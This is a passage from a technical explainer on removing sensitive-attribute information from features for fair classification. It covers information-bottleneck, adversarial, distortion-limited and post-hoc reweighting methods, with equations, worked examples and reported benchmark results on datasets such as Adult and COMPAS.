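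On the Adult dataset, Moyer and colleagues trained new probes on the finished codes. A probe with three hidden layers predicted sex with 77.6% accuracy from their codes and 88.2% from those of the variational fair autoencoder. Always guessing the larger group gave 67.5%. Both codes gave 84.2% accuracy in predicting income. The group-blind method therefore hid S much better without lowering accuracy on income, but the probe could still partly recover S.

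*A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* reports a larger difference, also on Adult. A random forest predicted sex with 60–64% accuracy from the paper's group-blind codes and 81–95% accuracy from the variational fair autoencoder's codes. The paper suggests that the autoencoder leaks because its encoder reads S. That may be part of the reason, but the autoencoder's KL term already penalizes information taken from S, and the two methods also use different penalties.

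The low probe accuracy doesn't prove that the codes are independent of group membership either. The majority group made up 67% of the data, so the forest did worse than always guessing that group. Separate estimates put the leakage of the group-blind codes between 0.01 and 0.08. If those figures are in nats, a leakage of 0.08 still allows a demographic parity gap of up to 43 percentage points.

### Keeping what S does not already explain

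*A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* also changes what the code has to keep. If Y is related to S, maximising I(Z;Y) rewards the code for storing S, while the fairness term penalises it for doing so. The paper avoids this conflict by rewarding only information that is useful to someone who already knows S. It defines one problem for a known label and one for an unknown label:

- Conditional privacy funnel (label unknown): minimise I(Z;S) while keeping I(X;Z | S) above a set level.
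- Conditional fairness bottleneck (label known): minimise I(Z;S) + I(X;Z | S,Y) while keeping I(Y;Z | S) above a set level.

The extra term in the second problem penalises details of X unrelated to S or Y, so the code becomes compact as well as fair. The first problem has the same solutions as the ordinary privacy funnel with a weight below 1. This limit on the weight excludes settings where the code can keep any amount of sensitive information.

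Both are easy to implement by adding S to the inputs of the decoder in a standard autoencoder, or of the label predictor in a standard bottleneck classifier. The paper tested this on images of handwritten digits in three colours, with colour as S. At the setting equivalent to β = 1, the codes no longer clustered by colour but still held information about the images. The exact objective at that setting does not favour such a code over an empty one, so this success depended on the approximation and the training.

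Gupta and colleagues also reward I(Y;Z | S) and point out a weakness. Suppose half of each group would repay, and Z = 1 only for repayers in group A and defaulters in group B. Z is independent of S, and together with S it identifies every repayer, so it gets the highest possible score under the objective. But a classifier given only Z can't predict repayment at all. Gupta and colleagues accept this risk because the conditional objective worked better in their experiments.

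### Setting a limit on leakage

In the methods so far, the designer chooses a weight, trains the sanitiser and then finds out how much sensitive information it leaks. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2018) lets the designer set a limit on the leakage directly. The method maximises I(X;Z | S) subject to I(Z;S) < ε, and adjusts the weights on the constraints during training. The paper shows that several earlier methods approximately solve the same problem with fixed weights.

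Limiting leakage requires a measure of it, and these methods offer two. The first is the average KL cost, which is always at least as large as I(Z;S), even though the encoder reads S. But capping this cost also limits useful information, so using it to hold leakage to 0.1 nats would leave at most 0.1 nats about everything else. The second measure comes from an adversary that predicts S from Z. Its estimate can be much closer to the true leakage, but it guarantees a limit only if the adversary is as good as possible. A designer can apply either limit or both.

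Song and colleagues give the user a choice between a reliable limit that removes a lot of information and a limit that removes less but may not hold. How far the stated ε can be trusted depends on the measure used to enforce it.

### Counting bits

Gitiaux and Rangwala's 2021 method limits information by using a short string of zeros and ones instead of adding noise. The encoder produces numbers between 0 and 1 and rounds each to 0 or 1. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute for it to adjust the network.

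This encoder adds no noise, so X determines Z, and I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the bit string. A second network estimates this entropy by predicting each bit from the bits before it. The easier the bits are to predict, the less information they hold. The network's average prediction loss is never below the true entropy, so reducing the loss lowers an upper bound on I(X;Z). Unlike an adversary, this network is trained to reduce the same loss as the encoder, which can make training more stable.

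The method never measures leakage during training, but probes recovered less of S as compression increased. On Adult, Gitiaux and Rangwala measured how far women's codes were from those of their ten nearest male neighbours. Compression reduced this distance by 30%, while a similar distance between income groups fell by only 8%. Bit strings gave better trade-offs than noisy codes on two of their four datasets and similar trade-offs on the other two. However, codes without noise can retain small differences between people that a strong probe can detect.

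SoFaiR extends the method so that one trained model covers many levels of fairness. It writes each number in the code as a string of bits and hides the last bits when the user asks for more compression. For example, 0.7 becomes 0.699 with eight bits and 0.6875 with five. A hospital could keep more detail for predicting heart disease, where sex is medically relevant, and less for predicting whether patients will pay their bills.

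Because each coarser code is a shortened version of a finer one, users can check which features lose detail first. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute, working hours lost detail first, followed by relationship status and occupation, and finally marital status. On a synthetic image dataset, training a single model took about 5 hours of processor time regardless of how many settings the user wanted, while training separate models for 16 settings took about 79 hours. However, the separate models gave a better overall trade-off there.

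### Replacing the decoder with a comparison

A decoder has to model every column of X, including columns that nobody needs. Many decoders also treat columns as independent once Z and S are fixed, which is often wrong for tabular data. A poor decoder makes the estimate of I(X;Z | S) too low, so the bound overstates leakage and training removes more information than necessary.

Gupta and colleagues avoid this by replacing reconstruction with a matching task. A network scores how well a code z fits a record x, and training compares the score of the true pair with the average score for codes from the same group:

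$$I(X;Z \mid S) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(z_i, x_i)}{\frac1M \sum_{j:\,s_j = s_i} f(z_j, x_i)}\right]$$

M is the number of people in the batch who share the person's value of S. Since all the candidates come from one group, storing S in the code doesn't help pick out the right one. Limiting the candidates this way has the same effect as giving S to a decoder.

The comparison also removes the unknown constant H(X | S). Subtracting the estimate from the KL cost gives an upper bound on leakage in nats, apart from sampling error. But the estimate can never exceed log M, which is about 3.5 nats for the women in a batch that contains 32 of them, even if their codes hold more information beyond S. This limit is lower for smaller groups, so their leakage will tend to look worse than it is.

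In practice, Gupta and colleagues had to weight the KL term and the comparison term differently, so their training loss no longer directly bounded leakage. The method still did better than the adversarial and decoder-based methods they tested.

A recent contrastive method shows why the signs in these objectives need checking. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) trains codes by pulling together those of selected pairs of people. It pairs each member of the privileged group who has a favourable outcome with a member of the other group who also has one, and pairs everyone else with someone who shares their group and outcome. In the paper's equations, I(Z;S | Y) has a positive sign in the quantity that training maximises, so the within-group pairs encourage the code to store S, although the paper describes the method as an information bottleneck that suppresses this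 term. The bottleneck argument therefore doesn't explain why the method reduced bias in the paper's experiments, which was probably because of the cross-group pairs.

### Turning a code back into features

A fixed classifier can't take most of these codes as input, but it can use records rebuilt from them by a decoder that also takes S as an input. The sanitiser encodes a person's record as Z, decodes Z with S set to the same value for everyone, and passes the rebuilt record to the classifier.

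If every person is decoded with the same value of S, the rebuilt record depends only on Z, a constant and perhaps some random noise, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain more information about S than Z does. Decoding each person with their own S would put the group differences back.

The choice of common value for S still matters. In the earlier SAT example, women's scores are higher and more spread out than men's. Suppose Z is how many standard deviations a person's score is from their group's mean. If S is set to "woman" for everyone, a man's score of 500 becomes 750, and a college with a fixed cut-off of 600 admits 31% of each group. If S is set to "man", the same college admits almost nobody, though the parity gap is zero in both cases. Choosing the value by coin toss for each applicant would admit about 15% of each group, close to the original total, but many decisions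 would then depend on luck.

Accuracy can fall for several reasons. Compression removes details that the classifier may rely on, and the decoder rebuilds records imperfectly. A rebuilt record may also predict the outcome poorly, because a man with a score of 500 won't necessarily perform like a woman with 750. If the decoder samples each column separately, it can also produce impossible combinations of values.

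Moyer and colleagues tested decoding with a changed S on handwritten digits, with the digit itself as S. They encoded an image of one digit and decoded it as others. Slant and line thickness usually carried over, but some styles did not, especially between curved and straight digits. This shows that a decoder can separate S from the rest of a record, at least for simple images. They did not pass the decoded images to a fixed classifier.

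### Hardness and exact independence

All of these methods produce approximations, which may be unavoidable. Bruno and Vaccaro prove that computing the best possible value of either the bottleneck or the privacy funnel is NP-hard, even when the full distribution of the data is known. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

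The proof starts from the hard problem of finding k points in a network that are all connected to one another. Bruno and Vaccaro turn any network into a data distribution on which a better code exists only if the network contains such a group, so a fast method for finding the best code would also solve the network problem. The result also covers the penalty form of the funnel for any fixed rational weight between 0 and 1, which includes the objective behind β-weighted compression.

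The practical consequences are limited. For the funnel, the proof rules out fast approximation to within 1/(4n²) bits, where n is the number of possible records. With 1,000 possible records, this is a quarter of a millionth of a bit, which for two equal groups would allow a parity gap of less than 0.1 percentage points. It remains open whether it is also hard to get within a larger error, such as a hundredth of a bit. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and some cases have exact solutions. If X determines Y, the best bottleneck code keeps R bits about Y, or all the information about Y if that is less.

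A disappointing trade-off from a trained sanitiser is weak evidence that no better trade-off exists, because training may have stopped at a code that small changes can't improve, even though a very different code would do better. Even the original algorithm of Tishby and colleagues guarantees only such a local optimum.

In *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) maximise I(Z;Y) while limiting I(X;Z) and requiring I(Z;S) = 0, so the code reveals nothing about the group. An empty code always meets these conditions, but a useful one exists only if some change in the mix of X values would alter the mix of outcomes without changing the mix of groups.

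The lender's yes-or-no feature fails this test, because any change in the share of applicants with X = 1 also changes the share from group A. A feature with three income bands can pass. Suppose the lowest and highest bands are equal in size, and group A makes up 30% of the lowest band, 50% of the middle and 70% of the highest. Suppose also that 40%, 80% and 90% of applicants in these bands repay, respectively. A code that records only whether someone is in the middle band is independent of S, because both groups are equally represented inside and outside that band. The code also helps predict repayment, because 80% repay in the middle band and 65% in the other two combined. But it treats the richest and poorest applicants the same, which a lender is unlikely to accept.

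When the budget R is above a critical level, the limit on I(X;Z) has no effect, and finding the best independent code becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve. Below that level, Zhong and colleagues provide an algorithm that converges, but possibly only to a local optimum. It requires a finite list of possible records and the joint distribution of X, Y and S. A lender would have to estimate that distribution from past applicants, so the code would be exactly independent of S under the estimated distribution but only approximately independent among new applicants.

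## How do adversarial methods remove sensitive information?

Adversarial methods measure leakage by training a second model, the adversary, to predict the sensitive attribute S from the cleaned features Z. The sanitiser, which produces Z, learns at the same time to make those predictions worse while keeping Z useful.

Jürgen Schmidhuber used an adversarial method in 1991 to learn codes whose parts are independent of each other. The approach became popular after 2014 through generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a model that distinguishes real data from generated data. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) applied it to fair classification.

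### The objective

Their method uses four neural networks. An encoder turns the features X into Z, a predictor estimates the label Y from Z, an adversary estimates S from Z, and a decoder rebuilds X from Z. Without the decoder, the game is

$$\min_{\theta,\psi}\;\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}[-\log p_\psi(y \mid z)] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[-\log q_\phi(s \mid z)], \qquad z = f_\theta(x)$$

The first term is the predictor's loss and the second is the adversary's. The adversary adjusts only φ, and because its loss has a minus sign, minimising that loss maximises the whole expression. The sanitiser adjusts θ to keep the prediction loss low and the adversary's loss high. The weight λ sets how much predictive accuracy is traded for hiding S. Without the first term, the sanitiser could minimise the expression by giving everyone the same code.

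The decoder adds a reconstruction loss with its own weight, which keeps information for tasks that nobody has specified yet. If the prediction weight is zero, the sanitiser needs no labels.

Edwards and Storkey compared their adversarial method with the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues on Adult and on hospital records of about 100,000 diabetes patients. They ran 100 random settings of each method and chose the best by accuracy minus a multiple of the demographic parity gap. The adversarial method scored higher at every multiple they tried, from 0 to 3, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

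### One training step

With alternating updates, training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of people with known X, Y and S, and compute Z for each.
2. Compute the adversary's loss. Hold the other networks still and move φ a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
3. Draw a new batch and compute both losses.
4. Hold the adversary still. Move θ and ψ a small step in the direction that lowers the prediction loss minus λ times the adversary's loss.

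(The update lines in Edwards and Storkey's printed pseudocode mix up the two sets of parameters, so anyone implementing the method should follow their text.)

A small example shows what happens in step 4. Suppose the code for a person in group A, who will repay, is the single number z = 1. The adversary multiplies z by 0.5 and applies the logistic function, which gives group A a probability of 0.62. The predictor multiplies z by 1 and gives repayment a probability of 0.73. A small increase in z would lower the predictor's loss at a rate of 0.269 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.189. The gradient that reaches the sanitiser is therefore

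$$-0.269 + 0.189\,\lambda$$

At λ = 1 this is negative, so the sanitiser increases z, even though that also helps the adversary. At λ = 2 it is positive, so the sanitiser decreases z. The sign changes at about λ = 1.4, but only for this step, because training keeps changing the other two models.

### Gradient reversal

Taking turns is slightly awkward in standard software, which is designed to lower one loss for all parameters at once. Ganin and Lempitsky found a way to train both sides in a single pass in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). They wanted classifiers trained on one kind of image, such as computer-generated street signs, to work on another, such as photographs. Their adversary predicted which kind of image a code came from, so the kind of image served as S.

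They placed a gradient reversal layer between the sanitiser and the adversary. On the way forward it passes z on unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ:

$$R(z) = z, \qquad \frac{dR}{dz} = -\lambda I$$

No real function has both properties, but software can apply one rule in each direction. In the example above, the adversary's gradient arrives at the layer as −0.189 and leaves as +0.189λ. The adversary sits behind the layer and receives its ordinary gradient, so it improves in the same pass in which the sanitiser moves against it. With step size μ and losses $L_y$ and $L_s$, the updates are

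$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial \theta}\right), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \mu \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial \phi}$$

Edwards and Storkey credit a later paper on this method, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), as their inspiration. This method and alternating updates aim at the same solution, but alternating updates make it easier to give the adversary several steps for each step of the sanitiser.

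### What an ideal adversary would achieve

The expected log loss of any adversary q splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(s \mid z)] = H(S \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[D(p(s \mid z)\,\|\,q(s \mid z))\big]$$

The adversary's loss is the sum of H(S|Z), which is the uncertainty about S that remains for someone who knows Z, and a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the adversary outputs the true probability of each group given Z, so the lowest possible loss is H(S|Z). Since I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z), and the sanitiser cannot change H(S), raising the loss of an ideal adversary lowers the mutual information by the same amount. Kairouz and colleagues give this result as one case of a more general theorem about adversaries with different losses.

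In the earlier example of a lender with one yes-or-no feature, an ideal adversary's loss is 0.611 nats on the original feature, 0.673 after random flipping and 0.693 after group-aware cleaning. A loss of 0.693 is what the adversary would get by giving each group a probability of one half. Subtracting each loss from 0.693 gives leakage of 0.082, 0.020 and 0 nats. With an ideal adversary, the game therefore minimises the same quantity as the privacy funnel and the fair bottlenecks.

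### Why a beaten adversary proves little

A real adversary has a limited architecture, and it has usually taken only a few steps since the sanitiser last changed. Its loss includes the divergence term, so

$$H(S) - \text{adversary's loss} \;\le\; I(Z;S)$$

The adversary gives a lower bound on leakage, and training the sanitiser lowers that bound. Gupta and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, because the true leakage can be far above the bound. The sanitiser can raise the adversary's loss either by removing information about S or by rearranging it into a form that the adversary misses, and the objective rewards both equally.

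For example, suppose half of group A has codes close to −1 and half has codes close to 1, while all of group B has codes close to 0. The groups are equal in size, and the noise in each code has variance 0.01. A logistic regression adversary can't do better than guessing, because the groups have the same average code.

| Measure of leakage | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| Logistic-regression adversary (lower bound) | 0 |
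| True I(Z;S) | 0.69 |
| Average compression cost (upper bound) | 2.06 |

The adversary's loss is the same as on perfectly clean features, but a classifier that approves codes near zero would approve everyone in group B and nobody in group A. Even a simple cut-off that approves codes above 0.5 would approve half of group A and none of group B.

The cut-off and the adversary are both linear rules, so matching the adversary's architecture to the classifier's doesn't solve the problem. Edwards and Storkey prove that a classifier's parity gap is no larger than the widest gap that any model of the adversary's type can produce. That bound holds here, since linear rules can produce a gap of 0.5. But the adversary is trained to minimize log loss rather than to find the widest gap, and the linear model with the lowest log loss here makes the same prediction for every code.

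The compression cost of an information-bottleneck method, by contrast, is an upper bound on the leakage, although at 2.06 nats it greatly overstates it. If the designer gets this cost below 0.02 nats, the leakage is below 0.02 nats too, and with equal groups no classifier can have a parity gap above 20 percentage points. But such a tight limit would also leave almost no information for predicting Y, so bottleneck methods tend to remove too much. An adversarial method penalises the sanitiser only for the information about S that the adversary detects, so it may remove too little without anyone noticing.

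The reweighted loss that Gupta and colleagues trained with no longer guarantees an upper bound, but their experiments still show the expected difference. They scored each method by the range of accuracy and parity combinations it could reach, with 1 as the maximum. On the Adult dataset, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues scored 0.24 when logistic regression made the final predictions and 0.09 when a random forest did. Gupta and colleagues' bottleneck method scored 0.31 and 0.30 with the same two classifiers.

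### Scoring the adversary group by group

Log loss averages over everyone, so mistakes about a small group count for little. Madras and colleagues replaced it with a score that gives both groups equal weight:

$$\text{score} = 1 - (\text{error rate in group A}) - (\text{error rate in group B})$$

The best possible score is the total variation distance between the groups' codes, the limit on every classifier's parity gap described earlier.

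Their illustration uses a minority of 5% and a code that is either 0 or 1. Out of 100 people:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 92 | 3 |
| Z = 1 | 3 | 2 |

Most people with either value of Z are in the majority, so an adversary trained with log loss always guesses the majority, and Z seems to reveal nothing about group membership. With the group-by-group score, the best adversary guesses the minority when Z = 1. It correctly identifies 92 of the 95 majority members and 2 of the 5 minority members, for a score of 0.97 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.37. If a classifier approved only people with Z = 0, the two groups' approval rates would differ by the same amount.

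Madras and colleagues somewhat overstate the problem with log loss. An ideal adversary would still detect about 0.03 nats of leakage, because its probabilities change with Z. An adversary scored only on its number of wrong guesses would detect none, because its best guess is the same for every value of Z. This is a counterexample to a claim by Kairouz and colleagues that the leakage measure for every loss in their family, which includes counting wrong guesses, reaches its minimum only when Z and S are independent.

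For equalised odds, the adversary also sees the true label, and the score adds up its error rates in four cells, one for each combination of group and label:

$$\text{score} = 2 - (\text{sum of the four error rates})$$

The best possible score equals the limit on the two error-rate differences given earlier.

In the earlier example with codes near −1, 0 and 1, the group-by-group score would lead even a linear adversary to place its cut-off at 0.5 and score 0.5. Log loss would give it zero, but the true distance is 1, so a better score doesn't make up for a weak architecture. Madras and colleagues also acknowledge that their score is harder to optimise with gradients.

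On the Adult dataset, each version of the score tended to give the best trade-off on the fairness measure it targets when gaps were small. Results were uneven at larger gaps, and Madras and colleagues attribute this to the instability of adversarial training.

They also tested whether the adversary needs Z as input. Using insurance records, with S indicating whether a person was over 70, they trained sanitisers and then fitted new classifiers for ten medical conditions not used in that training. The sum of the two error-rate differences, averaged over the ten conditions, was 0.26 for classifiers trained on the original features, 0.25 when the sanitiser's adversary had received only the predictions for the original task, and 0.16 when it had received Z.

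Training against an ideal adversary that sees only the classifier's predictions is equivalent to adding the classifier's fairness gap to the training loss. This is enough to address fairness for one fixed classifier, but not for new classifiers that use the same features.

### Making the adversary uncertain

Adversarial training can also cycle without converging. Suppose group A's code is w, group B's is −w, and the adversary multiplies the code by v to get its score for group A. Near zero, the adversary's success is roughly proportional to wv, so the adversary's updates raise this product and the sanitiser's updates lower it. If v is positive, the sanitiser lowers w until w is negative. The codes then identify the groups just as well, with the signs reversed. The adversary responds by changing the sign of v, and the cycle repeats. If both sides update at once with a step size of 0.1, the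 squared distance from the only equilibrium, w = v = 0, grows by 1% at every step.

*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) traces the problem to the sanitiser's goal. Raising the adversary's loss as far as possible makes the adversary confidently wrong, and with two groups, anyone can recover S by reversing a reliably wrong guess. The problem is less obvious with three groups. If the true group is the first, the probabilities (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) give the adversary the same loss, but the uneven set still carries information about S.

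They therefore train the sanitiser to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output, which is highest when every group gets the same probability. In the example with w and v, this amounts to minimising (wv)², so small steps shrink w towards zero from either side without crossing it. The sanitiser's updates also no longer use S, so its training can include people whose group is unknown.

Roy and Boddeti compared the usual objective with an entropy objective in a linear game with three parameters. When they held the predictor at zero, training with the usual objective circled the equilibrium, while training with the entropy objective converged. With a slightly different adversary, both converged.

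The new objective changes how training proceeds more than the solution it aims for. If the adversary is ideal, the average entropy of its output is H(S|Z), which the usual objective also maximises. Roy and Boddeti also state that, when S and Y are independent, the best sanitiser makes an ideal adversary give every group the same probability. This is true only if the groups are equal in size. If one group makes up 5% of the population and the features contain no information about S, an ideal adversary gives that group a probability of 5%.

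The first experiments used photographs of 38 people under five lighting directions, with lighting as S. The usual and maximum-entropy objectives both gave 89% accuracy in identifying the person, but a new probe predicted the lighting with 57% accuracy from the usual codes and 40% from the maximum-entropy codes. The difference was small on Adult, where a probe predicted sex with 67.7% accuracy from the usual codes and 65.5% from the maximum-entropy codes. Both figures are close to the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

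The maximum-entropy method did much worse in later tests. Gupta and colleagues trained a probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the method's codes from the Adult dataset, and it could not predict sex at all. After they rescaled each number in the code to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a routine step before fitting a classifier, the same probe predicted sex easily. On their benchmark, the method scored 0.14 out of 1 for Adult and 0 for a health dataset.

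Shrinking could explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it. If the sanitiser reduces w to 0.001, the adversary's output barely differs between groups, but multiplying the codes by 1,000 restores the difference. When Gupta and colleagues built a similar rescaling step into the adversary, however, the results hardly changed. A noisy code is safer against rescaling, because shrinking the signal while the noise stays the same size destroys information.

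### A hard limit on distortion

The weight λ is difficult to choose even if both the predictor and the adversary are ideal. In the lender's example, a group-blind sanitiser that minimises the objective leaves the feature unchanged for any λ below about 8.4, so the parity gap stays at 40 points. Above 8.4 it erases the feature, which closes the gap but makes Z useless. No value of λ makes random flipping, with its gap of 20 points, the best choice. Real training may stop somewhere in between, at a point that depends on details such as the step size. Edwards and Storkey found a smoother pattern on Adult, where the gap fell roughly linearly as they increased the relative weight on fairness, until further increases had little effect.

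Kairouz and colleagues replace the trade-off with a limit on how much the sanitiser may change the data:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{q}\; -\mathbb{E}[\text{adversary's loss}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[d(Z, X)] \le D$$

Here d measures the distance between a cleaned record and the original, for example as the squared difference, and D is the largest average distance allowed. The cleaned record has the same format as the original, and the method needs no labels. In the lender's example, allowing the sanitiser to change at most 25% of values results in the random flipping that no value of λ could produce. D is also easier to interpret than λ because it is in the units of the data.

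Ordinary training can't enforce a hard limit directly, so Kairouz and colleagues add a penalty to the sanitiser's loss:

$$\rho_t\,\big(\max\{0,\ \text{average distance} - D\}\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero while the sanitiser stays within the limit. The factor $\rho_t$ grows during training, so violations are penalised increasingly heavily. In each round, the adversary takes several steps and the sanitiser takes one.

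They tested the method on artificial data for which they could calculate the best answer. Each feature follows a bell curve with a different mean in each group, and the sanitiser may only shift the features and add random noise. The best solution adds no shift and puts the noise where the groups differ most. Suppose the groups are equal in size and there are two features, each with a variance of 1 in each group, with group means of ±2 for the first and ±0.5 for the second. With D = 1, all the noise goes to the first feature, which lowers the best adversary's accuracy from 98% to 93%. With D = 7, the second feature gets some noise too, and accuracy drops to 80%.

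In a test with 32 features, the best possible adversary did at most about 0.7 percentage points better against the trained sanitiser than against the calculated optimal one. So adversarial training can find a nearly optimal solution, at least when the sanitiser has such a simple form.

On Adult, the method brought the parity gap close to zero with about 79% accuracy in predicting income, compared with 84.5% from the original features. At a parity gap of 0.06, the methods of Edwards and Storkey and of Madras and colleagues were 2 to 2.5 points more accurate. Training without the label plausibly explains the lower accuracy, since the sanitiser then has no information about which details the task needs.

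When the sensitive attribute S was sex, accuracy in predicting it from cleaned face photographs fell to about 62%. Always guessing male would have been right 55% of the time. Ethnicity, which the sanitiser did not try to hide, could still be predicted with 74% accuracy. At moderate distortion, some of the cleaned images showed a face of the opposite sex. Kairouz and colleagues fitted new classifiers to the cleaned data, so these results don't show how a fixed classifier would perform on it.

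### Keeping the two sides in balance

The sanitiser learns only from the adversary's gradient. Edwards and Storkey observe that this gradient is uninformative when the adversary is weak and small when the adversary is very strong. If the adversary assigns the true group a probability of 0.99, the reversed gradient at its output has a size of only 0.01, so the sanitiser learns most slowly when its features reveal the most about the group.

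Ganin and Lempitsky tried a different loss for this situation, in which the sanitiser lowers the loss that the adversary would have if the group labels were swapped. This makes the gradient in this example 0.99 instead of 0.01, but they saw no significant improvement. They also increased λ gradually, to 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point, so that an untrained adversary would not disturb the sanitiser early on.

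Edwards and Storkey tried skipping the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above 90%, and skipping the sanitiser's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%. This sometimes helped, but the thresholds need to account for group sizes. On the Adult dataset, always guessing the larger group gives about 67% accuracy, so the lower threshold might never take effect.

Choosing between finished sanitisers is also hard. For domain adaptation, Ganin and Lempitsky recommend looking for low prediction error and high adversary error. In fairness work, this rule would favour sanitisers trained with weak adversaries. Madras and colleagues instead saved the sanitiser every 50 passes through the data, trained seven new classifiers on each saved version, and kept the version with the lowest median sum of error and fairness gap. This is more reliable but much slower, and the results apply only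 to the kind of classifier they trained.

Recent work has tried replacing the adversary or adding a guarantee. In *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) study networks of people, such as bank clients linked by similar payment behaviour. They attribute the instability of adversarial methods to vanishing gradients and to the two sides converging at different speeds. Their method replaces the adversary with the conditional fairness bottleneck, and they report better fairness, accuracy and stability on three real datasets. Luo and colleagues (2025) keep the adversary but combine it with a high-confidence guarantee on the parity gap.

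## How can features be cleaned for a classifier that is already deployed?

Most of the sanitisers described so far leave someone else to train a new classifier on Z. When the classifier is fixed, the designer can instead try changed records on it and adjust the sanitiser according to the results. How well this works depends on the vendor. Some vendors return only a decision or a score. Others also give access to gradients, which show how a small change in each feature would move the score, or to the numbers inside the network. (Frozen embeddings from large pretrained models are a related case, with methods of their own.)

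### Reweighting one group with predictions alone

The repair by Wang, Ustun and Calmon needs the classifier's predictions and an audit dataset that records X, Y and S for people in the population where the classifier is now used. It leaves the better-treated group's features unchanged and searches for a distribution of features for the other group, called the target group, that would minimize the fixed classifier's gap.

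The obvious distribution to aim for is the better-treated group's. This always works for demographic parity, because the classifier then receives the same mix of records from both groups. For error rates it can make things worse, as an example with two yes-or-no features shows. The classifier in this example predicts positive whenever the second feature is 1.

| First and second feature | Better-treated group | Target group | Tailored distribution | Truly negative, if in the target group |
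|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 45% | 8% | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 45% | 2% | 9% | 88% |
| 1, 0 | 5% | 72% | 41% | 12% |
| 1, 1 | 5% | 18% | 0% | 50% |

The false-positive rate is 46.1% in the target group and 21.0% in the better-treated group, a gap of 25.1 points. A value of 1 for the second feature is a good sign in the better-treated group but a bad one in the target group. Copying the better-treated group's distribution gives far more of the target group a value of 1, and the gap grows to 43.6 points. The tailored distribution reduces the gap to zero.

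The zero is slightly optimistic because the calculation assumes that a person's true outcome changes along with their record, but cleaning changes only the record. If the sanitiser reaches the tailored distribution with as few changes as possible and everyone keeps their true outcome, a gap of up to 1.7 points remains. The repair also cuts positive predictions in the target group from 20% to 9%, so it helps the group only if a positive prediction is something to avoid, such as a false alarm.

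To find the tailored distribution, Wang, Ustun and Calmon use an influence function, which measures how the gap M would change if the target group contained slightly more people with record x:

$$\psi(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{M\big((1-\epsilon)P_0 + \epsilon\,\delta_x\big) - M(P_0)}{\epsilon}$$

$P_0$ is the target group's current distribution and $\delta_x$ is a distribution made up entirely of record x. A positive value means that more people like this would widen the gap. For demographic parity, ψ(x) is just the group's approval rate minus the classifier's decision on x. In the opening example of a bank that approves 30% of group B, ψ is −0.7 for every approved record and 0.3 for every rejected one. For the false-positive gap the formula is

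$$\psi(x) = \frac{(1-\hat y_0(x))\,\big(h(x) - \text{FPR}_0\big)}{P(Y=0 \mid \text{target group})}$$

Here h(x) is the classifier's decision, FPR₀ is the target group's false-positive rate, and $\hat y_0(x)$ estimates the chance that a target-group member with record x is truly positive. The user has to train a small model on the audit data to produce that estimate.

The search then runs as follows:

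1. Give every record in the target group a weight of 1.
2. Compute ψ for each record and multiply its weight by 1 − εψ, where ε is a small step size.
3. Resample the target group according to the weights and measure the gap again.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the gap stops shrinking.

With ε = 0.1, the bank's first round multiplies the weights of approved records by 1.07 and of rejected records by 0.97, which raises group B's approval rate from 30% to 32.1%. Ignoring sampling noise, the rate reaches group A's 56% in the eleventh round.

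### From a distribution to a rule for each applicant

The weights describe the mix of records the bank would like to submit, but not what to do with the applicant at the counter. That is an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another:

$$\min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\gamma_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = p_i, \;\; \sum_i \gamma_{ij} = q_j$$

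A share $p_i$ of the target group currently has record i, and a share $q_j$ should have record j. $C_{ij}$ is the penalty for changing i into j, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the group changed from i to j. A person with record i receives record j with probability $\gamma_{ij}/p_i$. The user can forbid some changes, such as altering marital status, by giving them a very high penalty.

Every cleaned record is a copy of a real record from the target group, so this sanitiser can't produce impossible records, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment. But it needs a finite list of possible records, and its output is random, so a rejected applicant could apply again and get a different answer. Wang, Ustun and Calmon admit that this may make the method impractical for loans.

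They tested it with logistic regression classifiers on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants labelled by whether they reoffended. AUC here is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case in the target group above a random negative case in the same group.

| Target group | Gap repaired | Gap before | Gap after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | Demographic parity | 0.178 | −0.007 | 0.895 | 0.758 |
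| Adult, women | False negatives | 0.161 | 0.004 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| Adult, men | False positives | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.829 | 0.714 |
| COMPAS, white | Demographic parity | 0.079 | 0.018 | 0.704 | 0.667 |
| COMPAS, white | False negatives | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| COMPAS, non-white | False positives | 0.087 | −0.029 | 0.732 | 0.680 |

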